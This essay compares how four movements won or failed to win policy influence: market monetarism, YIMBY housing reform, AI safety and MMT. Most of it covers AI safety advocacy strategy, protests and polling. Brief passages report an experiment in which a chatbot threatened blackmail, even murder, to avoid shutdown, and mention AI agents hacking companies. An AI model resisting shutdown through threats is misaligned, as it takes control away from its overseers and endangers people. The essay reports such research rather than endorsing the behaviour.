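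In 2020 and 2021 Congress spent about $5 trillion on pandemic relief without raising taxes to pay for it, and many commentators said MMT had won. Nersisyan and Wray disagree in *Time to Celebrate Modern Money Theory*, although Wray is one of the theory's founders. They say the relief confirmed their description of how governments pay for things but "was not MMT", because their school had wanted jobs and help for those who had lost income, not cheques for well-off households. They do claim one convert, John Yarmuth, then chairman of the House Budget Committee, who openly embraced the theory. His support is stronger evidence of influence than anything the market monetarists can show, even though the relief did not follow the school's proposals.

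Sumner argued on Econlib in January 2022 that MMT had influenced nothing. Economists had long accepted that governments could combine spending with new money when interest rates were at zero, and Bernanke had recommended it to Japan in 1999. Donald Trump ran large deficits in 2019, and nobody called him a follower of MMT. Once inflation rose, people looked to the Fed to stop it, although MMT gives that job to Congress. Sumner was promoting a rival school, but his point about the Fed is hard to answer. One of his readers raised a better objection, that MMT's influence would be hard to detect because much of what the school wants is popular anyway.

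MMT stalled partly because economists scorned it, and economists staff the institutions that would have had to adopt it. Its proposals were also awkward. Politicians could take the attractive part, spending without matching taxes, and ignore the theory. The unattractive part required Congress to raise taxes whenever prices rose and to take over a job the Fed was already doing. Inflation then publicly discredited it all. Helgadóttir and Grosen add that a movement built on social media had no strong institutions to sustain it once news coverage faded.

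Modern monetary theory has not disappeared. Students on an online master's course in Australia set up an American advocacy group for it in 2025, according to Money on the Left's *Modern Money Lab U.S* (2026). But Dickson, who supports the theory, thinks a politician in New Zealand could hardly admit to holding it (*Chlöe Swarbrick Knows Something About Money*, 2026).

### What separates the cases

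| | Market monetarism | YIMBY reform | AI safety | Modern Monetary Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | The slump at the lower bound | Years of rising rents | ChatGPT, then the AI incidents of 2026 | The financial crisis, then the pandemic |
| Endorsers | Romer, Woodford, Goldman Sachs | Most economists who study zoning, the Obama White House | Hinton, Bengio, heads of AI companies | Ocasio-Cortez, Yarmuth, almost no leading economists |
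| Decision-maker | One committee at the Fed | Many state legislatures | States, the EU, national governments | Congress and the Fed together |
| Organised losers | None | Homeowners, cities, some unions and tenant groups | AI companies and their investors | None for the spending, taxpayers if taxes rose |
| Testable results | Quick: inflation and jobs | Slow: homes and rents | Very hard, since success means no disaster | Quick: inflation |
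| Step reached | Partly adopted, then dropped | Made binding and carried out | Safety plans made binding and carried out in places | Discussed by officials |

All four ideas spread online and all four had a shock, so neither factor can explain why two produced laws and two did not. A shock may be needed to get started, but MMT had one of the biggest in modern history and stayed on the first step.

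MMT had less support from experts than the others did. Such support seems to help an idea move from discussion to partial adoption, at least in institutions that experts run, but it did not preserve the market monetarists' gains.

Surprisingly, the two movements that faced the best-organised opponents, YIMBY housing reform and AI risk, are the ones that won binding laws, so organised opposition does not explain why a movement stalled. Opposition surely weakened those laws, as Wiener's concessions on housing and AI show. But nobody had strong reasons to fight nominal GDP targeting, and likewise nobody outside the economics profession had strong reasons to defend average inflation targeting in 2025.

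The number of decision-makers fits the outcomes better. Suppose each attempt has a one in five chance of success. The Fed reviews its strategy about every five years, so a movement gets two attempts in a decade and a 36% chance of winning at least once. If it can try ten state legislatures once each, the chance is 89%. Real attempts are not independent, since states copy one another's laws and share one another's doubts, but having many venues can still let a movement survive defeats that would end it if it had only one.

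How soon people can judge a policy's results appears to affect whether it lasts. Krugman described 2013 as a test of market monetarism, because Congress was cutting spending and raising taxes while the Fed bought bonds. Growth picked up slightly, and Sumner told Lee that his side had passed. Eight years later, inflation rose within a year of the Fed's new strategy, and the public could see it in supermarket prices. A zoning law's disappointing effect on rents takes years to appear, and by then its supporters may have amended the law. An AI safety law could fail completely without anyone noticing until an accident.

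Four cases are too few to rank these factors, especially as housing and AI policy both involve many decision-makers and slow results. Comparing two measures within the AI movement helps a little. Biden's order and California's SB 53 drew on the same forums, the same shock and many of the same endorsers, and both mainly required AI companies to disclose what they were doing. Only SB 53, which a legislature passed, is still in force.

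## The dispute over how AI safety should seek influence

AI safety advocates won their first government measures through researchers, donors and former forum members who talked to officials, with hardly any public campaign. Most voters never heard about these efforts. In 2025 Donald Trump undid part of that work, and AI investors began spending heavily against state laws. People who agreed about the danger then started arguing openly about how to persuade others to act on it.

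### The case for quiet persuasion

In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht urges donors to avoid mass campaigns. He argues that people join a movement for a broad idea and a specific demand, and judge it by progress on the demand. But the useful demands in AI safety change as the technology does. By 2025, a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4 would have been asking companies not to build something they had already surpassed, and leaders who dropped the demand would have looked like traitors. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union never had this problem, because its one demand kept its meaning.

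Success in reducing the risk of extinction is also hard to see. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can follow the number of deaths, but there is no comparable figure for extinction risk. Leicht expects a movement without one to drift towards causes that are easier to explain, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy it with laws that do nothing about catastrophe.

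Leicht also worries that a funded campaign would undermine support that already exists. He thinks the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If donors had spent the previous year organising it, the other side could have called it fake. Protesters can help moderates when the public sees the two as separate, but here the same donors might be paying for both. He prefers groups that speak for a particular set of people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse images.

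Gains won through quiet persuasion are easy to reverse. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in late 2025, credits this approach with President Biden's executive order, the British safety institute and parts of the EU's AI Act, but calls these successes fragile. Trump could revoke the order without annoying any large group of voters. Leicht's own example also supports his opponents' case, since many of those who defeated the ban on state laws, from governors to musicians, had voters or audiences behind them.

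### The case for a broad coalition

"Normies" is the forums' word for ordinary people. In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field had deliberately shut them out, partly for fear that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence, and that lobbyists, populist politicians and angry individuals had filled the gap. By then, Leading the Future, the AI industry's network of political funds, had reported raising more than $75 million.

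Some insiders had reached a similar view earlier. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews with 17 experts. They did not agree on the movement's mistakes, but they often mentioned too much reliance on theoretical argument, and several thought the movement was too insular. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong.

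Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress is bound to legislate on AI, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what the law covers. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns about extinction, wants to reach people through things they already worry about, such as their children or a data centre behind the school. On this view, fear of losing a job to AI and fear of losing control of AI are close enough that one can lead to the other.

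ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, relies on a simpler argument. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says that most voters and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, so think tanks that guard their respectability are trying to persuade people who have not yet been told about it. Gabriel Alfour devised ControlAI's plan for lobbying politicians directly, so he is defending his own method. But a demand for a ban does not go out of date with each new model, which answers part of Leicht's objection.

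Some evidence supports Leicht's other concern, that a broad coalition will forget about extinction. The British group Pull The Plug helped organise a march in London on 5 December 2026. The invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage as grievances but does not mention extinction. Supporters of a coalition can reply that extinction was already a low priority for the public. A 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that it ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

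Housing campaigners faced the same choice and united behind a remedy. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, similarly welcomes anyone who supports its remedy, whatever their reason. The coalition that Transformer describes would instead unite many causes against a shared opponent. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab doubts that a shared opponent is enough. She thinks the climate movement holds together because everyone in it wants to slow global warming. Hollywood writers, villages that oppose data centres and researchers who fear superintelligence share no such goal.

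Violence has sharpened the disagreement. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, and OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words. Leicht had warned of such events, though Transformer points out that decades of alarming talk about the climate did not lead to regular attacks on oil executives.

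### The charge that the movement sped up AI

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, rejects both strategies because each assumes that convincing powerful people of the danger will slow AI down. He argues that it has sped AI up. Besides the links between Yudkowsky's circle and DeepMind, he describes how Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped to found OpenAI months later. From 2015 the leaders of effective altruism invited AI companies to recruit at their conferences. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leading figures, one of them the head of Yudkowsky's institute, whether a campaign about the danger might inspire people to build the AI it warned about. By his account, both thought this plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh this risk.

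He expects the same from officials. If Washington comes to believe that AI will decide the future of humanity, it will fund military research, as it has with earlier technologies. He also sees no reason why delay would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse at solving problems, so a government that faces superintelligence in 2032 may handle it worse than one that faces it in 2027. He would rather people improved institutions in general.

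The forums and the companies are linked, but those links do not establish how much later AI would have arrived without them. Large technology firms had commercial reasons to develop it anyway. Landau-Taylor's prediction about Washington has not yet come true. Private companies still build the leading models, and the main bills in Congress would regulate those companies. McCoy's point also applies, because if officials are going to notice AI regardless, the movement would not keep them away from it by staying silent.

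The argument about delay overlooks technical research. Suppose that learning to control a very capable system needs ten more years of work, and companies will build the system in six. A four-year delay would give researchers enough time even if governments learned nothing from it. This only works if safety research continues at full speed during the delay, which is uncertain because some of it needs the newest models. Landau-Taylor would answer that nobody knows any of these numbers. He also wrote in January 2025 that there was no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and that claim has held up poorly. By November 2026 the heads of OpenAI were proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

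Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, shares some of this unease but wants the movement to get better at politics. He told the 2024 interviewers that it had put fundraising and back-room deals ahead of its public image, and that outsiders find it hard to trust stated motives that "lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". He has since argued that the movement is now large enough for its mistakes to harm whole countries. A small group can try many things and rely on a few great successes, but a group that shapes regulation has to make sure it does more good than harm. He cites environmentalism as a warning because he thinks it worsened climate change by blocking nuclear power. He therefore wants people in the movement to study the deep trends behind politics. The advice is sensible, but it is compatible with both Leicht's strategy and McCoy's.

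### The turn to the public in 2026

Campaigners acted before the argument was settled. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025, and met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. By April, groups worried about extinction from AI were paying popular video makers to explain the risk. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million.

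The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, roughly a sixtieth of what Leading the Future had reported raising. It is unclear what people learn from such videos, and the format rewards simple claims. The YouTube creator Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deeper in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views.

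Team Human's petition, *#TeamHuman*, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Creators with a combined 300 million subscribers are promoting it, though that figure counts people more than once if they follow several of the channels. The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) reported in mid-September that millions supported human control.

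Far fewer people have joined street protests. The September figures below come from Torrez (2026), *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, and the October figures from KQED (2026), *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*. The last two rows rely on Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout |
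|---|---|---|
| March | Stop the AI Race, outside Anthropic in San Francisco | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race, outside a technology conference in San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October | Walkout in 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen in San Francisco |
| 21 November | PauseAI rally for a moratorium | About 1,000 |
| 5 December | March Against The Machines, London | Hundreds |

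The October walkout shows how the organisers have changed. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded the group behind it, Irreplaceable, in August. Some signs in San Francisco called for water "for people, not data centers", although the rally's demand was still a freeze on development.

PauseAI's British branch began in 2023 with a two-person protest outside Google DeepMind and grew steadily over three years of campaigning. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026, after news that AI agents had hacked companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by 2030. One alarming fortnight brought far more growth than the previous three years, but the campaign still mattered because it gave frightened people something to join.

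### What voters think of AI

Americans dislike AI but mostly vote on other issues. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and finds Democrats and Republicans almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about it. An NBC News poll found that voters viewed AI less favorably, on balance, than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers fear technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In Britain, 72% told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

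These opinions had little weight in the November 2026 congressional elections. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Staff were guessing at voters' views, and they answered before the summer's AI incidents. But economic matters also led by a wide margin when the Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters in July which issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. In late October, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) put the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran first.

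A legislator can therefore vote for AI rules at little political risk, but also risks little by ignoring them. Industry money could easily matter more than public opinion here. Housing reformers had the same problem and hired lobbyists to deal with it. The polls also support both Leicht's claim that the public is already on the movement's side and McCoy's claim that this support has no effect until somebody organises it.

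Both camps fear that AI will become a partisan issue. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a former environmental campaigner, says his group must avoid what happened to climate change "at all costs". Officials have begun to split along party lines over AI, but voters have not yet done so.

### What funders learned from earlier movements

Open Philanthropy looked for precedents before it became the field's main donor. Luke Muehlhauser, who later led its grants on AI governance, chose cases that resembled the state of AI risk research in 2016 and about which good histories had been written. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he concluded that the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences and research centres, often work.

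Bioethics was his most thorough case. Doctors had neglected medical ethics, so theologians and philosophers took it up, with perhaps $10 to $20 million from foundations and other early funders. When courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were ready. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did. People worried about AI were in a similar position when governments came looking for advice in 2023, though they had to compete with computer scientists and companies.

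The neoliberals, who campaigned for free markets and smaller government, took much longer. A few thinkers met in 1938, and the economist Friedrich Hayek founded a society for them in 1947. He wanted them to win over academics and writers instead of chasing quick political gains. They had their ideas ready when inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. Muehlhauser thinks this familiar story leaves out that they may have succeeded mainly because big companies and rich people, who benefited from their policies, paid to spread them. He doubts that the same methods would work for ideas with no such beneficiaries, and no large company would benefit from a pause in AI development.

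Business support could also do harm. The first conservative public interest law firms in the United States depended on local businessmen, who dropped their principles whenever government intervention favoured their own firms. A 1980 report by Michael Horowitz advised donors to rely less on business and to compete in the universities, and many followed his advice. Meanwhile, Henry Manne was running economics seminars that 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990. The seminars are the closest of Muehlhauser's cases to the AI fellowships, although federal judges serve for life and a fellow may leave after a year.

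Two failures support the quiet side: cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. Advocates of both courted the press before they had done much science and were rude about scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. Muehlhauser is unsure how much this mattered, since the ideas may simply have been doubtful. The warning fits the early AI forums better than the campaigns of 2026, which can cite published experiments and Turing Award winners. The environmental and animal movements, which grew on many small donations, are the better precedent for the other side.

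A post on the effective altruism forum, *estimates on expected effects of movement pressure group*, notes that grant-makers often cite the conservative legal movement as proof that such spending can work, and asks whether anyone has worked out how often it does. Muehlhauser's cases can't be used to estimate this, because he chose them and most had succeeded.

### Where AI differs from housing and money

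The heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 warning about extinction, and their companies would have to carry out any policy that followed from it. Housing reform is the closest parallel, because builders profit from upzoning and must build the homes. But YIMBYs backed laws that outsiders can enforce by suing a city, and AI laws give outsiders less power. A company follows a safety plan it wrote itself under California's SB 53, and hires its own auditor under the White House accord.

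Cities can also try out zoning reform, and a failure in Auckland would not have harmed the rest of New Zealand. A similar trial of whether an advanced AI system would escape human control would be unsafe, because the escape might be the catastrophe. Market monetarism is the closer parallel to AI risk, since no central bank had ever tried its target. The Fed's staff could try it only in models, much as AI researchers look for deception or resistance to shutdown in artificial test settings. Sceptics can dismiss both kinds of evidence as products of the setup. Governments can test AI rules, as California is doing, but this shows whether companies comply, not whether the danger is real.

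People disagree about how much time the AI safety movement has to gain influence. Some in the movement expect superintelligence within a few years, while Landau-Taylor thinks there is no basis for any date. Earlier campaigns suggest that the strategies for seeking influence take very different amounts of time.

| Campaign | Start | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoliberal economics | 1938 | Dominant in the US and Britain by 1980 | 42 |
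| British campaign against the slave trade | 1787 | Act of 1807 | 20 |
| Market monetarism | 2009 | Weaker version at the Fed, 2020 | 11 |
| Apartments near transit in California | 2018 | SB 79, 2025 | 7 |

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade because it changed public opinion quickly, but slavery itself lasted about three more decades. The market monetarists had the most similar problem. They wanted to end a slump that was already under way, but the Fed adopted even a weaker version of their proposal only long after the slump was over. They kept the proposal ready for the next review, which makes sense if recessions recur. Someone who expects a single irreversible disaster cannot count on another chance, and so has more reason to accept a weak law now.

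Rivalry between countries discourages them from acting alone. A government that pauses its own companies bears all the losses, while a rival may catch up and the danger remains. Neighbouring cities have the same incentives over new housing, and YIMBYs solved that by going to the state, which could bind every city at once. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so campaigners ask for agreements instead. Stop the AI Race wants company heads to promise to pause if everyone else does, but such a promise has no effect until the others join. Open Philanthropy has also commissioned histories of nuclear nonproliferation and of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, and these may be better guides than any housing campaign. The movement is still divided, with some members wanting export controls that keep Western countries ahead of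 China and others wanting a treaty with China.
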